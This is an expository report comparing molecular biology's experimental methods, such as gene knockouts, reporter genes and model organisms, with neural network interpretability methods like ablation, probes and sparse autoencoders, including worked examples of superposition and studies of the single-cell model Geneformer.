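# Molecular Biology's Experimental Methods and Neural Network Interpretability: Which Correspondences Hold

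## The two sets of methods and the comparison between them

Molecular biology is the study of how the molecules in living cells, above all DNA, RNA and proteins, produce an organism's traits. In mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Nobody designed the parts of a cell or the inner workings of a network. Engineers choose the network's training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. Researchers in both fields therefore have to find out what the parts do by interfering with them and watching what happens.

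Interpretability researchers have borrowed some of their vocabulary from biologists. They write of "knocking out" part of a network and call small networks "model organisms". Judging whether the biologists' conclusions also apply to neural networks is harder, and requires understanding the basic terms of both fields.

### Genes, mutants and phenotypes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as a template for making a working molecule. The cell first copies the gene into RNA and, in most familiar cases, then reads the RNA to build a protein. Biologists call this process *expression*. Nearly all of a fly's cells carry the same genes, but a nerve cell and a gut cell differ greatly, largely because they express different ones. *Regulation* is the control of when, where and how strongly a cell expresses a gene. Much of it depends on regulatory sequences, which are stretches of DNA where certain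 proteins attach and raise or lower a gene's expression. Those proteins are products of other genes, so genes regulate one another. Biologists draw these interactions as a transcription network.

A *mutant* is an organism with an altered version of a gene, and its *phenotype* is its set of observable traits, from eye colour to behaviour. In 1910 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan found a white-eyed male among his red-eyed fruit flies. The mutation lies in a gene that geneticists still call *white*, after the eye colour of flies that lack its function. Geneticists could tell from the white eyes that the gene mattered for eye colour long before anyone knew what its product did. The phenotype gave little hint that this protein carries the raw materials of pigment into the cells of the eye, because losing a pigment, or an enzyme that makes one, could also have turned the eyes white.

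### Inside a transformer

Large language models are neural networks that predict what comes next in a text, and most of them use a design called the transformer. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It first gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the *residual stream*, and later layers receive the results of earlier ones through it.

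Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of one of its own models, describes attention layers as moving information between token positions and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers as processing information within each position, using collections of neurons. An attention layer contains several parallel *attention heads*, each of which selects certain positions in the text and carries information over from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, closely examines one type, the induction head. When the current token has already occurred in the text, an induction head finds what followed it last time and raises the score of the same continuation. In a passage that has already mentioned the Dursleys,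 such a head helps the network complete "Durs" with "leys".

A network's *weights* are the numbers set by training, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input text. A *component* is a built-in part of the network, such as a neuron, a head or an MLP layer. Researchers have to look for *features*, which are directions or learned units in the activations that they take to represent one concept each.

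At the end of the stack the network converts the last vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token it could produce next. To measure how much some part contributes to an answer, researchers often track the *logit difference*, the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. For the prompt "the capital of France is", this might be

logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = ln [ p(Paris) / p(Rome) ]

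where p is the probability that the network assigns to each word. A difference of 3 makes Paris about 20 times as likely as Rome. If disabling one head brought the difference down to 1, Paris would be less than 3 times as likely. In many experiments this number is the nearest thing to a phenotype, though a very narrow one. A geneticist can look over the whole fly and notice that something unexpected has gone wrong with the wings, whereas the logit difference registers a contest between two words and nothing else.

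### Four pairs of methods

| In biology | In interpretability | The biologist's question | The interpretability researcher's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout: a genetic change that abolishes the function of a gene | Ablation: replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input | What goes wrong in an organism without this gene? | What goes wrong in the network's output without this component? |
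| Reporter gene: a gene with an easily measured product, under the control of a regulatory sequence | Probe: a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations | When and where is this sequence active? | Do the activations carry information about this property? |
| Pathway diagram: a chart of which molecules act on which | Circuit graph: a chart of which components or features affect which | By what steps does a signal have its effect? | By what steps does an input lead to the output? |
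| Model organism: a species that biologists study to learn about others | Small model: a network simple enough to study thoroughly | What carries over to other species? | What carries over to larger networks? |

Researchers ask stronger and weaker versions of these questions. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour, and recommends it as a first step. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes the more guarded claim that ablation measures a component's causal importance but does not show the causal relationships between components. Morgan's work with flies fits this more guarded claim rather well.

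### Who has drawn the comparison

Practitioners have stated three of the four pairs, some more carefully than others. The knockout comparison appears in Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads. They analysed 34 transformers and, in the smaller ones, removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, by setting each head's contribution to the residual stream to zero and recording how the network's predictions changed. In an appendix on data collection, they call this "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout experiment because removing a gene can also give information about its function, but they do not develop the comparison further. In their introduction, they make a fuller comparison between their indirect approach and that of a neuroscientist who follows the brain's development, studies patients with injuries and perturbs brain function in animals.

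Later papers drop the qualifier. *Unboxing the Black Box* introduces the method as "Ablation, also known as knockout." *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses "knockout" as the name for replacing activations with zero or with a reference average, and traces the usage to interpretability papers from 2022 and 2023. Both definitions are purely computational, so the spread of the word is poor evidence that anyone has considered the comparison with genes and endorsed it.

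The model-organism pair has had the most deliberate treatment. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, point out that genomics and neuroscience advanced by concentrating on a few species such as *E. coli*, fruit flies, mice and macaques. They then ask which network ought to be the fruit fly of their own field, and report that researchers have not agreed on one. (AI researchers also use "model organism" for a network that they have trained to show a chosen fault, which is a different idea.)

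The forum post *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) describes mainstream interpretability as dissecting a model into small components, "much like a biologist mapping cellular pathways". The post calls for more work in the style of physics, which would look for a few general laws instead of cataloguing millions of parts, so the comparison is partly a complaint that the current approach is messy. Lindsey and colleagues draw maps of this kind, called attribution graphs, but compare them to a wiring diagram of the brain.

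The remaining pair, reporter gene and probe, is this report's reconstruction. Sharkey and colleagues discuss probes at some length without mentioning reporter genes. The two are paired here because each turns a hidden state into a signal that is easy to read. Practitioners did not propose this comparison, so its failure would not show that they were wrong.

The widest-ranging document on the biological side is *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note on the website of Chris Olah, a researcher in the circuits approach to interpretability. Olah calls the note rough, speculative and non-rigorous, warns that he might not stand by it after more thought, and describes himself as a lay person on evolution. He compares researchers who look inside networks to early anatomists at the first dissections, and distinctive patterns of weights to tissues. He likens a neural network to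 a transcription network, since both are graphs of excitation and inhibition. He also compares reusing the same weights in several places to the repeated segments of an animal's body, and features that compete during training to genes, or perhaps species, under natural selection. Other entries cover pleiotropy (one gene with several unrelated effects) and convergent evolution.

As a guide to method, the note has two limitations. First, its correspondences are inconsistent. Weights stand for DNA in one entry, neurons for genes in another, and features for genes in a third. This is acceptable in a list of suggestions, but researchers cannot apply a specific conclusion about genes to networks until they decide what corresponds to a gene in a network. Second, almost every entry compares structures or processes rather than experimental methods. The note mentions dissection and the study of tissues,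 but not knockouts, reporter genes or model organisms.

Lindsey and colleagues use the biological theme in their title and introduction. They hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. They add that the analogy "shouldn't be taken too literally", because cells are well defined and the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. This concession is substantial, because a cell has a membrane and two biologists at the same microscope will usually agree about where it ends.

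Olah is an author of both Anthropic papers and the note, so these are not three independent judgements that networks resemble organisms. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that many interpretability researchers also draw inspiration from neuroscience, and *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) presents ablation itself as a neuroscientific idea. Genetics is an attractive comparison because geneticists have worked out in unusual detail what the loss of one part, or of two at once, can show.

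### How to judge a correspondence

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to analyze analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes her method as listing the two systems in adjacent columns, with the better-known source on the left and the target on the right. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between an item on the left and its counterpart on the right. *Vertical* relations hold between items in the same column, such as one property causing another.

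Hesse also sorted the horizontal relations into three groups, using terms that the encyclopedia credits to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of whatever has not yet been placed in either group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of a scale model of an aeroplane, where the ratio of wing length to tail length belongs to the positive analogy and the wood belongs to the negative. Engineers build the model to investigate the neutral analogy, using the likenesses they are sure of. Sometimes the sorting goes badly, as with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which did well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

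A convenient way to sort correspondences between experimental methods is by stage of the experiment. A correspondence can hold for the *operation* (what the researcher does to the system), the *evidence* (the kind of result that comes back), or the *conclusion* that the evidence supports. Disabling a fly's *white* gene and zeroing a network's attention head look alike as operations, at least superficially, since each takes one part out of action and leaves the others in place. The evidence looks alike too, since in both cases it is a difference between an altered system and an unaltered one. The geneticist concludes that the gene is needed for red eyes. Can the interpretability researcher conclude, in the same sense of "needed", that the head is needed by the network?

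In Hesse's terms, the first two comparisons are horizontal, while the third concerns a vertical relation. Inferring something about the gene from white eyes relies on facts about flies, such as how the rest of the animal develops when the gene is not working. The corresponding inference about the head has to rely on facts about networks, which cannot be inferred from the resemblance between the operations, however close it is.

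Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers have been tempted to infer from a successful probe that a network uses some information, when the probe shows only that the information is recoverable. Likewise, an ablation can show that a component is causally relevant without establishing its computational role. Biologists were in a similar position for decades with the *white* gene, which they knew affected eye color in fruit flies before they knew what it did.

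Two methods can also use quite different techniques and support the same conclusion. For example, a biologist may draw the same conclusion from a mutation that destroys a protein as from a drug that blocks it. A pair of methods can therefore still be useful when their techniques don't match, so each level of the comparison needs its own check.

### The argument from likeness of method

All this would be a matter of vocabulary if nothing depended on it. What gives the comparison its interest is an argument that seldom appears in full:

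1. Biologists disabled genes, attached reporters, drew pathways and concentrated on a few model organisms, and by these means they learned how cells work.
2. Interpretability researchers have methods of the same kind.
3. So they can expect to learn how networks work.

Lindsey and colleagues write that progress in biology often follows new tools. The microscope let scientists see cells for the first time, and interpretability has recently gained tools of its own. They expect descriptive work to help their field as it helped biology, and they say the field has not yet found the right abstractions.

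The argument has the standard analogical form, in which two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further property, so the other plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "plausible". In the first, a claim is plausible if it passes an initial screening and merits investigation. The argument easily meets that standard, which would justify trying ablations and probes even if most of them later gave disappointing results. In the second, plausibility is a degree of probability, and the similarities have to raise it. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability, so the dispute becomes one about which resemblances are relevant.

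Two historical cases from the same encyclopedia show how much that matters. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real but gave his conclusion very little support. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound similar in structure to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also dull pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. The similarities he noticed were plausibly connected to how the drug worked, and he could test his guess without relying on the analogy. The operations that molecular biology and interpretability share, such as removing a part and observing what changes, could turn out to support further conclusions very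 little, as in Reid's case, or to suggest plausible guesses that can be tested independently, as in Schaumann's.

The second premise also assumes that networks, like cells, have parts with jobs that a person can describe. Knockouts taught biologists as much as they did partly because cells have such parts. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is guided by the belief that networks also have a human-understandable mechanistic description, and the field does not yet share a formal definition of such a description. The success of these methods in biology cannot establish that belief. A method that works well on a system with separable parts may return tidy-looking results on a system without them.

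In a passage that appears in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse values analogies because more is known about the analogy than about the subject it illuminates. Here, it is less clear which side is better known. Biologists have the longer record of experiments, but interpretability researchers have access to all of a network's weights, which Olah's note lists among the field's advantages over neuroscience. Geneticists have nothing comparable for a living fly. Researchers can therefore test many of the neutral items directly on networks, without relying on biology for the answer.

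An analogy can also lead researchers to look for the wrong thing. Nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as something like tuning forks, and for many years they searched spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body, until quantum mechanics explained the lines in a different way.

Similar methods can also be a reason to expect similar mistakes. Hu and colleagues use the history of neuroscience to make this argument. Neuroscientists first explained how the brain represents objects by pointing to single cells that responded to faces, and only later turned to the joint activity of many cells. Research on artificial vision networks then followed a similar sequence. Researchers found individual units that detected recognisable objects, and later learned that how selective a unit was poorly predicted how much it mattered for the task.

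## What corresponds to a gene: neurons, attention heads and learned features

All four pairs of methods require the researcher to already have a unit to remove, read out or draw as a node in a diagram. Geneticists settled on the gene early, but interpretability researchers have at least four candidates, and the same experiment can mean quite different things depending on which one they pick.

### What makes a gene usable as a unit

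Geneticists worked with genes for decades before anyone knew what a gene consisted of. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word in 1909, meant only that "something" in the sex cells helps to determine a property of the organism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* recounts. In breeding experiments with flies, Morgan noticed that some traits were inherited together more often than chance would predict, but not always. He inferred that genes lay in a line, that paired chromosomes sometimes exchanged segments, and that two genes would separate more often the further apart they lay. He and his students used the frequency of separation to map the genes' positions. In the late 1920s Hermann Muller and others showed that X-rays cause mutations, which suggested that a gene is a discrete object that radiation can hit and that still copies itself, with the damage, afterward.

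A gene has a location, parents pass it on, and it can change while its neighbours stay the same. A knockout relies on all three properties. The geneticist knows where to cut, the mutant differs from its siblings in that one gene, and another laboratory can disable the same gene in its own flies. None of these properties requires a gene to affect only one trait, and geneticists realised early that most genes affect many traits and that every trait depends on many genes. According to the encyclopedia, the only causal claim they could justify was that a difference in a gene produces one or more differences in the phenotype.

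The boundaries of a gene became less clear once biologists could read DNA. In the 1960s a gene seemed to be a continuous stretch of DNA that matched its protein piece by piece, a picture that *The emergence of the postgenomic gene* calls simplistic in hindsight. In splicing, cells cut up the RNA copy of a gene and join selected pieces. By joining different selections, they can make many products from one coding sequence, which Downes (2004) discusses in *Alternative Splicing, the Gene Concept, and Evolution*. Some of the regulatory DNA that a gene depends on lies well outside it. Between 5 and 14% of vertebrate genes physically overlap another gene, according to *Birth and death of gene overlaps in vertebrates*. Genes that share no DNA can still have overlapping functions, so losing one of them can have little visible effect.

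Twenty-five bioinformatics researchers spent two days defining "gene" and settled on "a locatable region of genomic sequence, corresponding to a unit of inheritance", plus a list of the kinds of region associated with it. The definition still includes both location and inheritance, though *Beyond the Gene* quotes it as a sign of trouble, which it may be.

### Four candidates in a network

| Unit | Location | Can a researcher change it alone? | Does another individual have the same one? |
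|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | A mapped stretch of chromosome | Usually | Yes, by descent |
| Weight | One entry in one matrix | Yes | Only in copies of the network |
| Neuron | One position in an MLP layer | Yes | Only in copies, though similar neurons recur elsewhere |
| Attention head | One slot in an attention layer | Yes | Only in copies, though similar heads recur elsewhere |
| Learned feature | A direction across many neurons | Only through the tool that found it | Disputed |

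Of the four, a weight meets the criteria most clearly but is the least useful. Its nearest counterpart is probably a single letter of DNA.

Neurons and attention heads match genes less well when it comes to inheritance. If a company trains an existing model further, the new version inherits the old weights, so it makes sense to speak of the same head in both. Two networks that started from different random weights have no common ancestor in that sense, and the third head in layer five of one shares only its position with the third head in layer five of the other. Similar parts, such as induction heads, do develop independently. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares this with the separate evolution of echolocation in dolphins and bats, which seems right. Because the parts develop separately, a researcher who wants to repeat an ablation in a second such network must first look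 for the equivalent part.

A neuron is a plausible counterpart to a gene only if the network's architecture makes its coordinate special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could multiply a network's word vectors by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse. The network would behave identically, but its individual coordinates would mean something entirely different. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary in this way. In an MLP layer, a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates special and features more likely to line up with them, though often they don't.

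### Many effects and many signals

*Pleiotropy* is the influence of one gene on several traits. In phenylketonuria, a mutation disables the enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into tyrosine, and patients can develop intellectual disability, eczema and unusual pigmentation. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* attributes these symptoms to the loss of a single catalytic activity.

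How common pleiotropy is depends on how one counts traits. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, found that only 287 of 4,999 human genes in a catalogue of inherited disorders were linked to a single broad category of abnormality. In one large dataset on common traits and diseases, about 60% of genes affected just one cluster of traits, and in another, about 41% did.

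*Polysemanticity* is the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated concepts. The note on biology and deep learning pairs it with pleiotropy and suggests that one might hold lessons for the other. Disabling a pleiotropic gene or a polysemantic neuron can cause several faults with no obvious connection, but the underlying mechanisms usually differ. A pleiotropic gene typically makes one product with one function, which then has several downstream effects. A polysemantic neuron outputs a single number that mixes several signals, and later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

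A geneticist who sees scattered defects is therefore often right to look for a common cause. The same search would mislead someone who had ablated a polysemantic neuron, because the defects may have no common cause.

The fruit-fly gene *foraging*, which affects behaviour, is one exception. It has 21 RNA transcripts, according to *Deciphering pleiotropy*. They all encode the same enzymatic core but differ in the parts that determine its targets, and separate regulatory sequences can switch them on in different tissues. This is still not quite polysemanticity, because the cell keeps the products separate. Geneticists, too, may not know whether a gene has one function or several. *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* describes how one early fault in a worm embryo can cause many later defects, so the number of functions a gene has can't be inferred from the number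 of defects.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation of polysemanticity is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these directions to represent more features, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two of them are seldom active at the same time.

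Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were almost always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

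An even smaller case shows what this does to an ablation. Suppose a network represents rain, chess and money with two neurons, whose values may be negative, using three directions 120° apart:

rain = (1, 0)  chess = (−½, √3/2)  money = (−½, −√3/2)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neuron values by that concept's coordinates, adds the results and sets a negative sum to zero. On a text about chess, the chess reading is ¼ + ¾ = 1. The rain reading is −½ and the money reading is ¼ − ¾ = −½, so both become zero. The readings distinguish the concepts perfectly when only one is present. If rain and chess occur together, the reading for each is only ½.

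Zeroing one neuron gives the following readings, in the order rain, chess, money:

| Text about | Intact | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chess | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| Money | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ¾ | 0, ¼, ¼ |

Without neuron 1, the network no longer detects rain, but chess and money also lose a quarter of their strength, so the label "rain neuron" would describe only part of what it does. Without neuron 2, the network cannot distinguish chess from money. It still detects rain just as well, so a researcher who tested neuron 2 only on texts about rain would conclude that it does nothing.

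Neither ablation removes one concept without affecting the others. For these three texts, subtracting the chess *direction* in proportion to the chess reading erases chess and leaves rain and money unchanged, because their chess reading was already zero. On a text that mixes rain with chess, it also raises the rain reading from ½ to ¾, so the change is not perfectly isolated. Still, in this toy network the direction is a much better counterpart to a gene than the neuron is.

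It is less clear how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reviews work in which polysemantic neurons form by accident during training, from factors such as noise. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

### How researchers obtain features

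In the toy example the directions were known in advance. In a real network researchers have to find them, and the usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector *h*, converts it into a much longer list *z* whose entries are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild the original from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

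ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

Here σ is a function that removes negative values, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using too many entries of *z* at once. TopK versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest entries. After training, each column of W_dec is a direction in the original network's activations. Researchers call the set of these directions a dictionary. They look at the texts on which an entry of *z* is active, decide what those texts have in common, and call the result a feature. A *transcoder* has the same layout but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation in an attribution graph.

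A feature is thus an inferred unit, as Morgan's genes were. He mapped them using breeding statistics alone. By the 1930s, researchers could match those positions to landmarks seen on chromosomes under the microscope, and this agreement between unrelated methods was strong evidence that the map described something real. A feature needs comparable support, and a modest test would be whether a second SAE also finds it.

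### Whether a second dictionary contains the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so unrelated features would rarely meet this threshold. Two runs shared 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had a larger dictionary of 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. Agreement between runs was higher with an older type of sparsity penalty and lower with larger dictionaries.

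The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are unique, complete and indivisible. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others represented information it already had in a different form. They then trained an SAE on another SAE's directions, which split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds because one active entry incurs a smaller penalty than three. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is reasonable for a tool, but geneticists don't choose the number of genes in a genome to suit an experiment.

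One reply is that individual features vary between runs but together span the same subspace. Similarly, two surveyors can use different pairs of arrows to describe every position on a flat map, as long as the arrows in each pair don't lie along the same line. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable tenth mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, and masking them did little damage to the model's predictions. Together, though, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. The researchers also built an artificial dataset with features packed into a two-dimensional plane, and the SAEs recovered the plane but found different directions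 within it.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a reason to expect this. A standard sparse autoencoder ties each feature to one direction. If a concept takes up several dimensions, the training objective rewards using more directions inside its subspace than are needed to describe it. The days of the week may be such a concept, because the activity of one group of GPT-2 features traces a loop through them.

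This reply preserves reproducibility but somewhat weakens the comparison with genes. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features together use roughly 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space has, so ablating that region would not count as removing one thing. The region may contain smaller stable pieces, but Gerasimov and colleagues leave that to future work. They add that their mechanism may not account for every unstable feature. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated tests could still give high scores to explanations of those features, but few of the features recurred between runs, so a feature that is easy to label is not necessarily a real unit.

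Two papers from October 2026 are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are exactly sparse sums of features, and those features occur in rich enough combinations, then the efficient dictionary is unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features on a single input. They predicted that small SAEs would find the most common features, and that larger ones would keep these and add rarer ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned at a still larger size, as the theory implies. They tested embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search, so we don't yet know whether the pattern holds in the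 inner layers of a chatbot.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the problem to the SAE itself, which computes all its entries in a single quick pass. Their method instead solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. On synthetic data with known features, it recovered nearly all of them in 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed badly. On real vision and language models, the directions it learned were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE methods.

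These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Each finds some features that recur across dictionaries, and the proportion depends on the dictionary's size and type and on the model. To that extent, a core of reproducible features looks fairly secure. But the dictionaries all assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so their agreement is weaker support than microscopy provided for Morgan's maps. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against the levels above and below.

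### Heads and features in a model of the cell

Researchers have run rough versions of these checks on networks trained on biological data. Geneformer is a transformer trained on data from about 30 million cells instead of text. Its tokens are genes, ranked by how strongly a cell expresses them. Its developers hoped that strong attention between two genes would indicate that one regulates the other.

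Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked all 324 of Geneformer's attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships, then zeroed the top-ranked heads to see whether the model became worse at predicting which genes respond to a knockdown. The score is the chance that the model ranks a gene that responded above one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The intact model scored 0.704. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads left the score between 0.701 and 0.704, with no significant change. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a tiny but statistically significant drop.

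This result could mean that resemblance to known biology was a bad guide to which heads matter and that the signal is spread over the network, but it may also reflect which layers the removed heads were in. The attention pattern of layer 13 also scores 0.704 by itself, and zeroing every head in layer 14 left the result at exactly the baseline. This is what one would expect if the score came from layer 13, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones. The regulatory signal is strongest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have been too late in the network to affect the score, while a random 20 would include some early ones. Removing the "regulatory" heads did affect the model's output, disturbing its logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

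In a follow-up study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched the unit to SAE features, ablating 120 of them in Geneformer one at a time and recording which features in later layers responded. Some of the links look like textbook biology. For instance, removing a DNA-repair feature weakened a feature for the response to DNA damage. Among links where both features had biological annotations, 52.9% shared at least one term, but some pairs share over a hundred terms, and pairs with annotations that broad will often overlap by chance. When tested against real knockdown experiments, the model correctly predicted whether a gene's expression would rise or fall 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes are active together rather than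 which genes control others.

Kendiukhov calls a link "inhibitory" when ablating one feature *reduces* the activity of another, and about 80% of the links in the main Geneformer experiment are of this kind. A geneticist who saw one gene's expression fall after the loss of another would instead conclude that the missing gene had been activating it.

The two Geneformer studies measured different things, so they don't show that features are a better unit than heads. One tested whether ablating heads hurts a prediction about cells. The other tested whether ablating features changes activity elsewhere in the network, which almost any substantial ablation will do. On the one test that concerned real cells, the features did only slightly better than chance. A fairer comparison would ablate heads and features in the same cells and score both against the same knockdowns, measuring the effect at the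 end of the network, where every head can influence it.

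## Gene knockouts and ablation: removing one part

Kendiukhov removed Geneformer's attention heads by setting their output to zero. Using the heads' average output instead, or their output on a different cell, might have led to a different conclusion about the same heads. Geneticists also have several ways to disable a gene, and they choose one based on what they want to learn.

### Ways to lose or gain a gene's function

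To knock out a gene with CRISPR, a researcher gives a cell an enzyme that cuts DNA and a short piece of RNA that guides the enzyme to the gene. The cell repairs the cut, but often loses or gains a few letters of DNA. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra letter changes how they read everything after it and usually creates an early stop signal. Flies and mice carry two copies of most genes. Researchers therefore mate animals that each have one damaged copy, and on average a quarter of the offspring have two. They compare these mutants with their unaffected siblings, which are otherwise genetically similar and grew up in the same conditions.

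An *allele* is one version of a gene. A null allele has no function, while a partial allele has some. Flies with a null allele of *white* have white eyes, but those with the partial allele *white-apricot* have yellowish-orange eyes. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, define a knockout by its aim of abolishing a gene's function, so researchers still have to check whether they achieved it. One classical check is to pair the allele with a chromosome that lacks the gene. If the allele is null, flies with this pairing look like flies with two copies of the allele. If it is partial, they usually have a more severe defect than flies with two copies.

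In a knockdown, the researcher leaves the gene intact and reduces the amount of working RNA or protein, usually without eliminating it. One way is to add short strands of RNA that cause the cell to destroy the gene's messenger RNA. A *conditional* knockout removes the gene only in certain tissues or after a certain time. In mice, researchers usually place two short DNA markers around the gene and supply, only in the chosen tissue, an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between them. Removing a gene from one tissue can do more harm than removing it from the whole animal. El-Brolosy and Stainier cite mice that lack the gene *Sirt1* everywhere and have no obvious liver defects, whereas mice that lack it only in their liver cells develop fatty livers.

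The fastest of these methods acts directly on the protein. Researchers attach a tag to it, and when they add a particular drug, the cell's disposal machinery destroys the tagged protein, often within an hour. This lets them study proteins that a cell can't grow without, because the cells grow normally until they add the drug.

Researchers can also make an organism produce more of a gene's product, or produce it in tissues that usually lack it. In the 1990s Walter Gehring's group switched on the fly gene *eyeless* in tissue that would normally form legs and wings, and patches of eye grew there. Such overexpression shows what a gene can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

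A *rescue* experiment puts a working copy of the gene back into the mutant. If a white-eyed fly's descendants that receive a working copy of *white* have red eyes, then the loss of that gene, rather than accidental damage elsewhere, caused the white eyes. A rescue may leave other changes in place. In mouse cells without the gene for β-actin, a structural protein, related actin genes are more active than usual, and one of them remained more active after researchers restored β-actin.

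### Ways to ablate a component

Write A(x) for a component's output on an input x. Ablation methods differ in what they put in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main options:

| Method | What replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, drawn at random |
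| Counterfactual ablation | Its output on a version of x with the relevant detail changed |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least harm to the network's predictions |

An attention head both selects positions and carries information over from them, so researchers can choose more finely what to remove. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares two such choices in the language models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one condition, the researchers zeroed the output of the 1% or 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads. In the other, they only blocked these heads from attending in the induction pattern.

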